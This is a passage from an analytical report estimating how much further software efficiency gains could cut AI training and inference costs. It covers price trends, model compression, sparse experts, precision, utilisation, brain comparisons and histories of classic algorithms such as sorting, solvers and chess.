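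*GATE*'s figures also describe an implausible system. If it sorts images into 1,000 categories using 40 measurements of each image, its 40,000 parameters are just enough to give each category one weight per measurement, leaving none for computing the measurements from the pixels. The 400,000 tokens amount to 1,000 images, so the system would have to reach 89% accuracy after seeing one photograph of each category once.

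The corrected figure isn't reliable either, since it depends heavily on the dataset and on d. Bubeck and Sellke estimated 1e10 to 1e11 parameters for ImageNet, but they call this highly speculative. They used the full 14 million images and an effective dimension a couple of OOMs below the roughly 200,000 numbers that describe an image. They cite the estimate of 40 dimensions but doubt that it suits the theorem, partly because tightly clustered data behave as if they had more dimensions.

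Using *GATE*'s method with each set of assumptions gives these results:

| Value of n | Dimensions | Parameters | Training FLOP | OOMs below ViT-Huge/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 categories | 40 | 4e4 | 1e11 | 10.6 |
| 1.28 million images | 40 | 5e7 | 1.6e17 | 4.4 |
| 14 million images | 40 | 5.6e8 | 1.9e19 | 2.3 |
| 14 million images | about 700 | 1e10 | 3.4e20 | 1.1 |
| 14 million images | about 7,000 | 1e11 | 3.4e21 | 0.1 |

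None of these rows gives a real limit, because the theorem is about fitting the training data smoothly, while the question in *GATE* is about accuracy on new images. A model can be accurate without being smooth. Many image classifiers label ordinary photographs well but fail when someone changes the pixels slightly. Training can also stop before the model fits the noise in the labels, and Bubeck and Sellke note that the theorem then doesn't apply. An accurate model could therefore have fewer than n × d parameters, and the true minimum could be lower than any figure in the table.

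It could also be higher, because the theorem gives the minimum number of parameters a smooth model needs but doesn't guarantee that a training method can find good values for them in a single pass through the data. Peter cites work on one simple kind of network that never becomes robust, however many parameters it has. He also extends the theorem to new cases, including data in which each sample depends on the one before, but his results still concern smooth fits, so they don't make the ImageNet calculation any sounder.

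### What the proofs exclude

A learner has to read the data it learns from, which sets a weak lower limit on training computation. Suppose, as a guess, that becoming an AI researcher requires at least 1e9 bits of information that the learner can't work out for itself. One FLOP takes in two numbers, or 32 bits at the usual 16 bits each, so training would need at least 3e7 FLOP. Starting from 1e28 FLOP, downward headroom would be at most about 20.5 OOMs. If the learner needed a hundred times as much information, headroom would be at most about 18.5 OOMs.

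Even the top of Forethought's range, 16 OOMs, is below both limits, although Forethought measures upward headroom. A much tighter limit would require a proof that no fast algorithm can learn what AI researchers know. Computer scientists can't yet prove this kind of result even for the planted clique problem, which, unlike AI research, has an exact mathematical definition. The existing proofs rule out unlimited savings and learning from patternless data, but they allow a ceiling close to the efficiency of human learning or one 10 OOMs above it.

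## Estimating the remaining headroom in inference cost

The cost of running a trained model is easier to analyse than the cost of training one because it breaks down into a few well-understood parts, some of which have a calculable minimum. Savings here count as downward headroom and let the same chips run more AI researchers.

### How fast prices have fallen

The best records of inference cost track prices rather than computation. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Epoch AI, 2025) follows the price of the cheapest model that could match the scores of well-known models on several benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell 40x a year. GPT-4 scored 33% in March 2023 at $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53% at $0.12. For other scores, prices fell 9x to 900x a year,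 but the fastest falls were recent and Epoch wasn't sure they would last.

Prices per token can be misleading because reasoning models generate thousands of tokens before they answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates the cost of running each model through a whole test. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year among the models that offered the best value. The cost fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band of GPQA scores, but by a factor of only 1.7 in the lowest.

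New capabilities also get cheaper faster than old ones. A later Epoch AI study, *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026), estimates that prices fall 13x a year on average. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the price of achieving a record score falls about 66% a quarter at first (75x a year) and 32% a quarter after two years (less than 5x a year). The study suggests that a new capability may carry a scarcity premium until competitors catch up, in which case some of the early fall reflects a shrinking premium rather than a lower cost of inference.

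Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. Quality-adjusted list prices per token fell about 40% (1.7x) a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and they didn't fall in the last six months of that period. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found similar rates, with prices halving every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones.

Zhu's index covers models at every level of quality, including many that are poor value, while the faster estimates track only the cheapest model that reaches a given score. The faster estimates are more relevant to the loop, because a developer trying to run as many AI researchers as possible would use the cheapest suitable model. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and couldn't establish a decline. This is weak evidence against Epoch's 13x, because the token counts came from a single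 measurement in mid-2026 and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier.

### How much of the fall is software

Prices also fall because chips get cheaper and sellers accept lower margins. To separate these causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and host, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. They divided the open-weight price trend by the fall in hardware prices, which left about 3x a year for software. Cheaper chips and thinner margins would then account for the other 1.7x to 3.3x.

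*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the software gain at 3.22x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.54x to 6.75x, but warns that this estimate rests on two benchmarks and a few open models over a short period. Gundlach and colleagues point to a study of energy use that found a similar gain, 3.1x between 2023 and 2025. If that is the total for two years, however, it is only about 1.8x a year. At the 3.22x rate, software improvements use up about half an order of magnitude of headroom each year.

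Individual price cuts are even harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced price cuts of 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and credited more efficient serving. Outsiders can't tell how much of the difference between the two cuts came from commercial decisions.

Meanwhile, the best models have become more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a leading model on a benchmark rose 3x to 18x a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. About half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending. Developers in a software-only loop might likewise use cheaper inference to run smarter automated researchers instead of more of them.

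### What determines the cost of a task

A model performs about two FLOP, one multiplication and one addition, for each active parameter and each token. Leaving out attention, the part of a Transformer that looks back at earlier text, the cost of a task is roughly

chip-seconds per task = (2 × active parameters × tokens) / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation)

Distillation and sparse expert layers reduce the number of active parameters, which are the ones used to process a given token. Lower numerical precision raises the chip's peak speed, and better memory handling raises utilisation, the share of that peak speed that the software achieves. A model that reasons more concisely uses fewer tokens.

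### Smaller models with the same score

The models in Epoch AI's data have shrunk as well as becoming cheaper. These are some of the cheapest models that matched GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects:

| Date | Model | Parameters | MMLU score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 43.9% | $60 |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 13B | 13 billion | 45.0% | $0.56 |
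| December 2023 | Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 45.3% | $0.20 |
| September 2024 | Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 64.0% | $0.08 |

The price fell 750-fold, and a 58-fold reduction in model size accounts for most of that on a logarithmic scale. The remaining factor of 13 came from chips, margins and better serving. Model size fell about 4x a year, but the size needed for a fixed score must have fallen faster, since the last model scored much higher than GPT-3.

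Other estimates imply faster progress. AI Frontier, an anonymous website, reports that the model size needed to pass a fixed threshold fell 142-fold in two years. That matches the step from Google's PaLM (540 billion parameters) to Microsoft's Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion). The "Densing Law", a trend that other researchers fitted to open models, has capability per parameter doubling every 3.5 months, which is nearly an 11-fold gain each year. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, illustrates this trend with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter one from 2023. But that is only a tenfold gain in three years, whereas the law predicts more than a thousandfold.

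Models small enough to run on one consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI. Some of this progress comes from distillation, and some from training small models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, which costs more in training but saves money every time the model runs. The trend in model size already includes the gains from distillation, so multiplying the two would count those gains twice. Developers also tune small models for popular benchmarks, so a small model that matches a large one on MMLU may still be worse at other tasks.

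### How many facts a parameter can hold

A model can't shrink indefinitely without losing knowledge. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) trained models on made-up facts, each with a subject, an attribute and a value, and found that they stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even after the researchers rounded the parameters to 8 bits. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain combined.

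*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) found 3.6 bits per parameter by training models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so the models must have memorised whatever they got right. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels and found only about 0.8 bits. The three experiments differ in what the models had to store and how they were trained, and each figure is what one method achieved, not a proven maximum. A 16-bit parameter can hold at most 16 bits, so a better training method might store several times as much.

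There is little sign of this happening yet. Li wrote 1,400 questions about facts that a model can't work out, such as an obscure museum's founding year. Among 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, size predicted scores well. At a given size, the estimated gain for newer models was 1.6 percentage points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If factual knowledge followed the Densing Law, the gain would have been about 15 points a year.

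The link with size may be somewhat exaggerated, because Li dropped questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong. But that filter doesn't obviously hide improvement over time. Reasoning skill now needs fewer parameters, while obscure knowledge needs as many as before, so smaller models that match larger ones on reasoning tests may be losing facts that those tests don't cover.

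The need to store knowledge limits how far a model's memory use can fall much more than how far its computation can fall. In a mixture-of-experts model, parameters that aren't used for one token can still store facts needed for another. Li found that the total number of parameters predicts such a model's knowledge better than the number of active parameters does. A developer could therefore reduce the computation per token while keeping a large store of knowledge.

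Facts can also be stored outside the model. If a founding date could be any of about 500 years, it holds about 9 bits of information, so storing a million of these dates at 2 bits per parameter takes 4.5 million parameters. A database can hold them in about a megabyte, and the model only has to be able to look them up. But each lookup adds text for the model to read, and reading 1,000 tokens of search results takes about as much arithmetic as writing 1,000 tokens. So it makes sense to look up rare facts and memorise common ones, and a researcher also needs to know enough to recognise what is worth looking up.

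At a guess, an AI researcher must learn 1e9 bits, which would fit in 500 million parameters at 2 bits each. Today's leading models are far larger, so they could shrink a lot before storage became the limit. The size needed to reason well is probably a tighter limit, but nobody knows what it is.

### Sparse expert layers

In a sparse expert layer, a small router sends each token to a few of the layer's many subnetworks, called experts. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the design of its V3 series in unusual detail. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Most of its layers have 256 experts, and the router picks eight for each token.

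The saving is less than the full 18-fold ratio, because a model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would presumably be better. Estimates of the saving in training computation run from 2x to 20x. Gundlach and colleagues found that, among open models, expert designs offered the best value at moderate and high accuracy, and dense models offered the best value at the lowest. They suspect that experts stop being useful below a certain size. The expert models were newer, so other improvements may explain part of their advantage.

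Making V3 sparser by picking one expert instead of eight would cut its active parameters by just under half, even if it did no harm to quality. Based on V3's published dimensions, the eight chosen experts account for about 20 billion of its 37 billion active parameters. The rest, including attention, are active for every token, so a developer would have to shrink these shared parts as well to save much more.

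### Numerical precision

Models traditionally store each parameter as a 16-bit number. With 8 bits, a parameter takes half the memory, and an Nvidia H100 does the arithmetic twice as fast. DeepSeek has already made this gain by training V3 mostly in 8-bit arithmetic.

A parameter can't store more knowledge than it has bits, which limits the saving from cutting parameters from 16 bits to 1. A model that holds 2 bits of knowledge per parameter needs at least 2-bit parameters, and one that holds 3.6 bits needs larger ones. If a developer rounded such a model to 1 bit, it would need more parameters to hold the same facts, which would undo much of the 16-fold saving that the smaller size would otherwise give. This limit doesn't apply to a model whose parameters are mostly unused, or to one that looks facts up.

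Existing chips also limit the gain from rounding to fewer bits. An H100 can't do arithmetic faster in 4-bit than in 8-bit numbers, although the smaller numbers save memory. Newer Nvidia chips do 4-bit arithmetic faster. On fixed hardware, a model that already runs at 8 bits can therefore gain between nothing and a factor of two in peak arithmetic speed, depending on the chip. In 2024, the investment firm a16z doubted that this kind of rounding would keep producing rapid gains.

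### Memory traffic and idle chips

Chips often spend more time waiting for data than calculating, because they must read each active parameter from memory to produce a token. An H100 can read about 3.35e12 bytes per second and do about 2e15 8-bit FLOP per second, or roughly 600 FLOP per byte read. Processing one token takes only two FLOP per one-byte parameter, so the chip has to process about 300 tokens at once, from different users or different AI researchers, to make full use of its arithmetic units. When a router picks eight experts out of 256 for each token, each expert processes on average only one token in 32, so the system needs nearly 10,000 tokens at a time.

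Attention makes large batches harder to run because the model stores numbers for every earlier token in every conversation. With standard attention, a model of V3's shape would store about 2 million numbers per token. DeepSeek compresses this to about 35,000, a 57-fold saving, which lets many more conversations share a chip. At 16 bits each, those numbers still take up about 560,000 bits, while 17 bits are enough to identify the token itself. The gap in memory is more than 4 OOMs, but closing it completely would mean recomputing everything the model had computed about the earlier text.

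Compressed storage doesn't remove the arithmetic of attention. In V3, attention takes as much arithmetic as all the active parameters once the text reaches about 4,400 tokens. DeepSeek's V3.2, from late 2025, reduces this by limiting attention to about 2,000 selected earlier tokens, though selecting them still requires a small calculation for every earlier token.

Speculative decoding also uses idle arithmetic capacity. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them together, reading its parameters from memory once instead of several times. V3 can guess one extra token itself, and DeepSeek reported that 85% to 90% of these guesses were right and that V3 generated text about 1.8 times as fast as a result. Speculative decoding doesn't reduce the arithmetic, and wrong guesses add to it. Its benefit shrinks as batches grow, because larger batches leave less capacity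 idle. Unpredictable text also limits how far ahead any model can guess.

For all of these methods together, the limit is 100% utilisation. In 2025, DeepSeek reported that each server with eight chips similar to the H100 produced about 14,800 tokens per second. At 7.4e10 FLOP per token, that is about 7% of peak speed, or perhaps 15% including attention. Perfect utilisation would therefore raise output 7x to 14x. Training runs often reach 30% to 40% utilisation. AI systems are beginning to help raise utilisation. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of using GPT-5.6 Sol to find calculations that the software could do in advance, skip or run in parallel, so that chips spent less time idle.

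### Fewer reasoning tokens

Newer reasoning models sometimes reach the same answer with far less text. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) compares two OpenAI models on a set of university-level maths problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27%. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 got the same score with 5 million, a fall of almost 9x in eight months. The cost fell by less, because OpenAI charged more per token for GPT-5.2.

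Some reasoning is necessary, however. In a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, who has written about the cost of long reasoning, Epoch AI agrees that reinforcement learning enables new tasks largely by teaching models to use longer outputs well. Many harder tasks take more steps. An AI system doing research must read the code, run the experiment and look at the result, however concisely it thinks. The possible saving is therefore probably largest on problems that models already solve easily.

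### Remaining gains for one open-weight model

DeepSeek's V3 series is a useful example because its parameter counts and serving speed are public, although newer open-weight models have overtaken it. The ranges below are rough guesses based on the evidence above and cover only methods that already exist.

| Source of savings | Remaining gain | Overlaps with |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer active parameters, through better training, distillation and sparser experts | 3x to 30x | Reasoning tokens, utilisation |
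| Lower precision | 1x to 2x | Utilisation |
| Higher utilisation, including attention memory, speculative decoding and batching | 2x to 8x | Precision, active parameters |
| Fewer reasoning tokens | 2x to 10x | Active parameters |

At the top of the first range, V3 would have about 1.2 billion active parameters. That is ambitious, but within three years of GPT-3, a model with 58 times fewer parameters matched its score on MMLU. V3 would be harder to shrink because it already uses distillation and sparse experts.

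Multiplying the low ends of the ranges gives 12x, or 1.1 OOMs, and multiplying the high ends gives 4,800x, or 3.7 OOMs. The high figure is too large, since a smaller model usually needs more reasoning to get the same answer. If the first and last rows together can give at most 100x instead of 300x, and precision adds nothing once utilisation is high, the high estimate falls to 800x, or 2.9 OOMs. At 3.22x a year, headroom of 1.1 to 2.9 OOMs would last about two to six years.

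The possible gain could be larger than this estimate, which leaves out any design that might replace the Transformer, as the Transformer replaced the LSTM. But part of the estimated gain has already been achieved, since newer models are more efficient than V3.

### Comparison with the brain's running cost

The reading speed of 250 words a minute used earlier is about 5.6 tokens per second. V3 needs about 4e11 FLOP per second to generate text at that rate, not counting attention. The central estimate for the brain is 1e15 FLOP per second, about 2,400 times as much, and even the low end of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, 1e13, is 24 times as much. AI systems therefore already appear to use less computation than people to produce text, although they appear to use far more in training.

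Comparing energy use gives a similar result. If one of DeepSeek's servers draws 10 kilowatts, its 14,800 tokens per second amount to about 2,700 streams of text at human reading speed, each using just under 4 watts. A brain uses about 20 watts. But V3 may use less power partly because it does less. It can't do everything a researcher does, and a brain also sees, moves and learns while it reads.

Comparing the cost of completed work avoids some of these problems. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, looks at the longest tasks that leading models can complete half the time, with length measured by how long a person takes. It estimates that the models do these tasks for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have got longer. However, human wages have little to do with the brain's energy use, and model prices include the seller's margin.

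The number of AI researchers that fixed hardware could run depends heavily on how much computation each one needs. At DeepSeek's reported speed, one chip runs about 330 copies of V3 at human reading speed. Forethought instead assumes that an automated researcher needs as much computation as an expert's brain, which would take about three H100s at 15% utilisation. These starting points differ by a factor of about a thousand, which is more than all the remaining savings estimated for V3.

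## Using mature computational problems as a comparison

Researchers have worked for decades to make computers sort lists, plan factory production and play chess more efficiently. For some problems, they have also proved the minimum number of steps any algorithm needs. They can therefore check how much efficiency improved before it reached the limit, and whether progress slowed on the way. Nobody can do this for AI training, because its limit is unknown.

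Some gains grow with the size of the problem. Sorting n names by comparing every pair takes about n²/2 comparisons, while a good method takes about n × log₂ n. That is 50 times fewer for 1,000 names and 25,000 times fewer for a million. A constant-factor gain, such as better use of a chip's memory, is the same at every size. A heuristic, or rule of thumb, can speed up the cases that come up in practice without helping in the worst case.

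### A survey of 113 problems

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) traced the history of 113 algorithm families through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. Each family contains the algorithms that solve one problem exactly. Sherry and Thompson counted an algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with problem size. The average family had just 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm.

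Almost half of the families barely improved, even for large problems. At the other extreme, 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because someone replaced an algorithm whose steps grew exponentially. In between, the gains depended heavily on problem size:

| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
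| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Every row of the table describes the same discoveries, which help more on bigger problems, much as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with training computation. A developer whose training runs stop growing stays in one row, so the same discoveries stop becoming more useful to it.

Algorithms with better growth rates could have worse constant factors, which would cancel some of the gain. Sherry and Thompson checked this by counting the steps of the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families, and found that constant factors had hardly changed.

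The largest gains in the survey should be interpreted carefully because they are measured from very bad algorithms. For example, some orders of multiplying a chain of matrices (grids of numbers) take far less arithmetic than others, and a chain of 30 matrices has about 1e15 possible orders. By 1981 there was a method for choosing the order whose steps grow only as n log n, or about 150 steps here, ignoring constant factors. That is a gain of about 13 OOMs over trying every order, which nobody would have done. AI training starts from a much better method, since developers already adjust all of a model's parameters together in the direction that reduces its error, rather than trying out combinations of values.

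### How many problems have reached their limit

Liu (2021), in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, looked up the best proven lower limit for each of the 113 families. For 64% of them, the best known algorithm already matches the limit, apart from constant factors. For another 15%, the gap grows more slowly than the problem size.

Those figures somewhat overstate how finished the field is. About 15% of the limits depend on unproven conjectures, although most computer scientists believe them. Liu also counts NP-hard problems, which probably need exponentially many steps, as having reached their limit. But cutting the number of steps from 2^n to 1.5^n, which would save 12 OOMs at n = 100, would not count as progress in the survey.

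In the 1970s, 33% of the known families improved, but only 7% did in the 2010s. Liu suggests that many problems had no room left to improve, which explains part of the slowdown but probably not all of it. If 36% of the families still have room to improve, the 7% that improved in the 2010s are about a fifth of those that could. The equivalent share in the 1970s was above 33%, because that figure is a share of all families, including some that had already reached their limit. Sherry and Thompson suggest that the remaining improvements may be harder to find, or that researchers may have moved to approximate methods.

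Memory use has improved less than speed. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) extended the survey to 118 families and found that in nearly 80% of them, no new algorithm had ever reduced how fast memory use grows with input size. Many had little room to improve, since 84% now need working memory at most proportional to the input size. In 17% of families, the fastest algorithm uses more memory than a slower one, and this share has been rising. A developer with fixed hardware may therefore not have enough memory to run the fastest algorithm.

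### Sorting

Sorting algorithms reached their efficiency limit almost immediately. A list of n items can be in n! orders, and each comparison of two items can at best rule out half of the remaining orders. Any comparison-based method therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which is 18.5 million for a list of a million items.

Merge sort, which John von Neumann described in 1945, repeatedly splits the list, sorts the parts and merges them. It needs at most 19 million comparisons for a million items, only 2.5% above the minimum. The obvious method, comparing every pair, would take 26,000 times as many, or 4.4 OOMs more. Reaching the minimum would reduce merge sort's comparisons by only about 0.01 OOMs.

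Programmers have kept making sorting faster by constant factors. In 2023, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaDev system had found sorting routines up to 70% faster for very short lists, but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items. Other methods take advantage of patterns in typical data, for example by leaving already sorted stretches intact.

The limit also applies only to methods that compare items. To sort a million exam marks between 0 and 100, a program can count how many times each mark occurs and then write the marks out in order. This takes about 4 million simple steps and no comparisons. It beats the proven limit by using the fact that the marks are small whole numbers, which the proof doesn't assume. A limit on today's kind of neural network might likewise not apply to a different kind of learner.

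### Matrix multiplication

Neural networks spend most of their computation multiplying matrices. The schoolbook method for multiplying two N × N matrices takes N³ multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.81. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had reduced the exponent to 2.376 by 1990, and other researchers had reached 2.371 by 2024. It can't be below 2, because a program must read all N² numbers in each matrix.

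This table shows how many times fewer steps each exponent implies if one ignores constant factors:

| Year | Exponent | Saving at N = 1,000 | Saving at N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.81 | 4x | 9x |
| 1990 | 2.376 | 75x | 1,300x |
| 2024 | 2.371 | 77x | 1,400x |
| Lower limit | 2 | 1,000x | 100,000x |

Most of the theoretical progress came in two decades. The next 34 years added only about 5% at N = 100,000, even though up to 1.9 OOMs may remain at that size. Liu found no better proven limit than 2, but cites work showing that the known approaches can't reach 2. Nobody knows whether progress has nearly stopped because the true limit is close or because the current approach is exhausted.

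Almost none of this helps in practice. The Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm and its successors have such enormous constant factors that Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation. Programmers occasionally use Strassen's method for very large matrices, but its extra additions and memory traffic offset part of the saving.

Constant factors have mattered far more than better exponents. The LessWrong post *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* compares a simple Python program with a standard numerical library. The simple program took 130 to 140 seconds to multiply two matrices with N = 1,000, and the library took 40 milliseconds. The library was over 3,000x faster, while even the best possible exponent would give only a 1,000x gain at this size. But AI developers have used such libraries from the start, so they can't make this gain again.

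In 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs and a computer tests them, had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Strassen's method takes 49, and nobody had beaten it for this case in 56 years. Applied recursively, the new method would need 12% fewer multiplications for matrices with about 4,000 rows. Its exponent, 2.79, is too high to affect the theoretical record. AlphaEvolve also made one of the multiplication kernels used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut training time by 1%. Both results show that AI systems can improve code that experts have studied for decades, but the gains were small.

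### Linear and integer programming

Linear programming means finding the best plan under linear constraints, such as what a factory should make given its machines and materials. In mixed-integer programming, some of the answers must be whole numbers, such as how many trucks to buy. This makes the problem NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Companies pay well for good solvers, and researchers have kept old versions to compare with new ones.

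Linear programming solvers became much faster and then nearly stopped improving. Gurobi (2017), a company that sells a leading solver, describes a production planning problem with 1.6 million variables. The earliest solver version compared would have taken a month to solve it, a 1997 version took 1.5 hours, and a 2003 version took 59 seconds, for a total speedup of 43,500x, or 4.6 OOMs. But Gurobi reports that linear programming algorithms had made little progress since 2004. One reason may be that most users were satisfied, since slow linear solving was the bottleneck in only about 2% of mixed-integer problems.

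Mixed-integer solvers gained even more. Two statistics papers report the gain from software alone. *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (2015) gives 580,000x between 1991 and 2013, and *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) gives 780,000x between 1991 and 2015. Hardware became about 570,000 times faster between 1993 and 2015. Multiplying the 780,000x software gain by the hardware gain gives a combined speed-up of around 450 billion. Mittelmann, in *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, puts the historic speed-up at a trillion.

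A later study, *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch and colleagues, 2022), found much smaller gains. It credits hardware with 20x, linear algorithms with 9x and mixed-integer algorithms with 50x. As yearly rates, the mixed-integer figures are:

| Period | Gain from software | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 to 2013 | 580,000x | 83% |
| 2013 to 2015 | 1.3x | 16% |
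| 2001 to 2020 | 50x | 23% |

The evidence for a sharp slowdown is weaker than it seems. The middle row depends on the difference between two rounded totals. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) examined 1,892 mixed-integer problems and found a steady doubling every 13 months for 21 years. At that rate, software would have gained about 1,000x in the eleven years after 2001, 20 times the gain Koch and colleagues found over almost two decades.

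The two studies treat problems that old solvers couldn't finish differently. Koch and colleagues say that their averages considerably underestimate progress, because new solvers finish many problems in seconds that old ones couldn't solve in any reasonable time. A gain of this kind has no finite ratio. AI has the same difficulty, since no amount of computation would have let a 2012 language model write a working program. (The steady trend also underestimates progress somewhat, because it counts an unfinished run as if it had finished at the time limit.)

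Progress in linear programming has since resumed. *cuPDLPx* (2025) presents a solver for graphics chips. Older methods repeatedly solve large systems of equations, which is hard to divide among thousands of small processors. The new approach mostly multiplies a matrix by a list of numbers, which suits graphics chips well, although it needs many more rounds. New companies have also entered the field, and *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* reports that some solvers launched since 2019 already rank among the best. So linear programming had not reached its limit during the flat years. But the recent progress relied partly on a different kind of chip, which a software-only loop on fixed hardware wouldn't have.

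### SAT solvers

SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of yes-or-no variables can be given values that satisfy every condition in a list. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs, among other things. No known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case, so nearly all practical progress has come from solving typical instances faster.

Until the late 1990s, the main method was to guess the value of a variable, work out the consequences, and backtrack after reaching a contradiction. Newer solvers also record the cause of each contradiction as an extra condition, so they don't repeat the mistake elsewhere in the search.

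Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran old and new solvers on a computer from 1999 and one from 2019. They used 200 test problems and allowed 15 minutes for each. The table shows the average number of problems solved by three old solvers (1996 to 2003) and three new ones (2016 to 2019):

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
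| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

Twenty years of software progress helped slightly more than twenty years of hardware progress. If the count instead includes every problem that at least one of the three solvers could solve, the new solvers on the old computer and the old solvers on the new computer tie at 124.

Upgrading both hardware and software helped far more than the separate gains would suggest. Hardware alone added 27 solved problems and software alone added 41, but together they added 138. Fichte and colleagues also tested solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style. His basic solver of the older kind solved six problems on the old computer and four on the new one, so better hardware did not help it. His solver that records contradictions went from 31 to 98. Much of the value of a good algorithm was that it could use a faster machine, and fixed hardware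 would again limit that gain.

These are counts of solved problems, so they can't be converted into OOMs. Fichte and colleagues had to choose problems small enough for the old computer, and they warn that other test sets might give different results.

### Chess engines

Chess has exact rules, but no computer can calculate every game to the end, so engines have to estimate how good a position is. Sherry and Thompson left chess out of their survey because nobody can verify the best move. Chess is therefore more like learning than sorting is. The board has a fixed size, so all gains come from constant factors and from better judgement about which moves to examine.

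IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions per second. In 2009, Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires running on a mobile phone. It performed at a rating of about 2,900, above Kasparov's, while examining fewer than 20,000 positions per second. That suggests software efficiency improved by 4 orders of magnitude in twelve years. The comparison is rough because the phone's opponents were much weaker than Kasparov and the two machines did different amounts of work on each position.

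Chess engines later improved sharply again by changing how they judge positions. In 2017, the self-taught AlphaZero beat the leading engine, Stockfish, winning 28 games, drawing 72 and losing none. In 2020, Stockfish's developers replaced most of its hand-written rules for judging positions with a small neural network. They reported that the new version won ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against the previous one.

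Ratings may level off even while engines improve, because most games between very strong engines end in a draw. Developers now often test engines from unbalanced opening positions so that more games have a winner. AI benchmarks have a similar weakness, since scores near 100% stop showing improvement.

### How progress slows and stops

A single algorithm can improve rapidly up to its limit. One problem in the survey is to find the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. In 1977, the known method took n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Researchers cut this to n², then to n log n, and in 1982 to n, which is the limit because a program must read the whole list. For a million numbers, the three improvements cut the number of steps by 6, 4.7 and 1.3 OOMs. The gains shrank, but all three came within five years, and a year before the last one, there was little sign that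 progress was about to stop.

A problem can also be at its limit for decades before anyone knows. Comparing two sequences of length n, such as strands of DNA, has taken roughly n² steps since 1968. In 2015, researchers proved that a much faster method is impossible if a certain conjecture is true. Until then, the lack of progress could also have meant that nobody had found the right idea. When progress on linear programming stalled in 2004, faster methods were still possible but required new ideas. So slow progress is only weak evidence that a limit is near.

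Progress looks smoother when a measure combines many problems or many techniques. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* partly attributes the steady trend in mixed-integer solvers to averaging over problems of varying difficulty. These solvers also combine many techniques, so when one stops improving, another can take over. Across the survey, the share of families that improved fell gradually over four decades, although individual families stopped improving abruptly.

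AI software also combines many components, so its returns parameter will probably decline gradually as more of them reach their limits. But it may decline less smoothly than the solvers' did. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two inventions, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, account for most of the past efficiency gain at large scale. If future gains also depend on a few inventions, progress could stall for a while and then jump, which a smooth mathematical curve for the decline would not show.

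### How far the comparison applies to learning

A more efficient sorting program must still produce the correct output. Learning has no exact specification, and a slightly wrong model can still be useful, so developers can trade accuracy for computation. They can also change the training data, not only the algorithm. Learning therefore has more ways to improve than an exact problem.

The record of approximate algorithms only partly supports this. Algorithm Wiki, a database that grew out of the survey, summarises a study of about 300 of them. Among problems with both exact and approximate algorithms, the approximate ones improved immensely faster for around a sixth, but hardly improved on the exact ones for about half.

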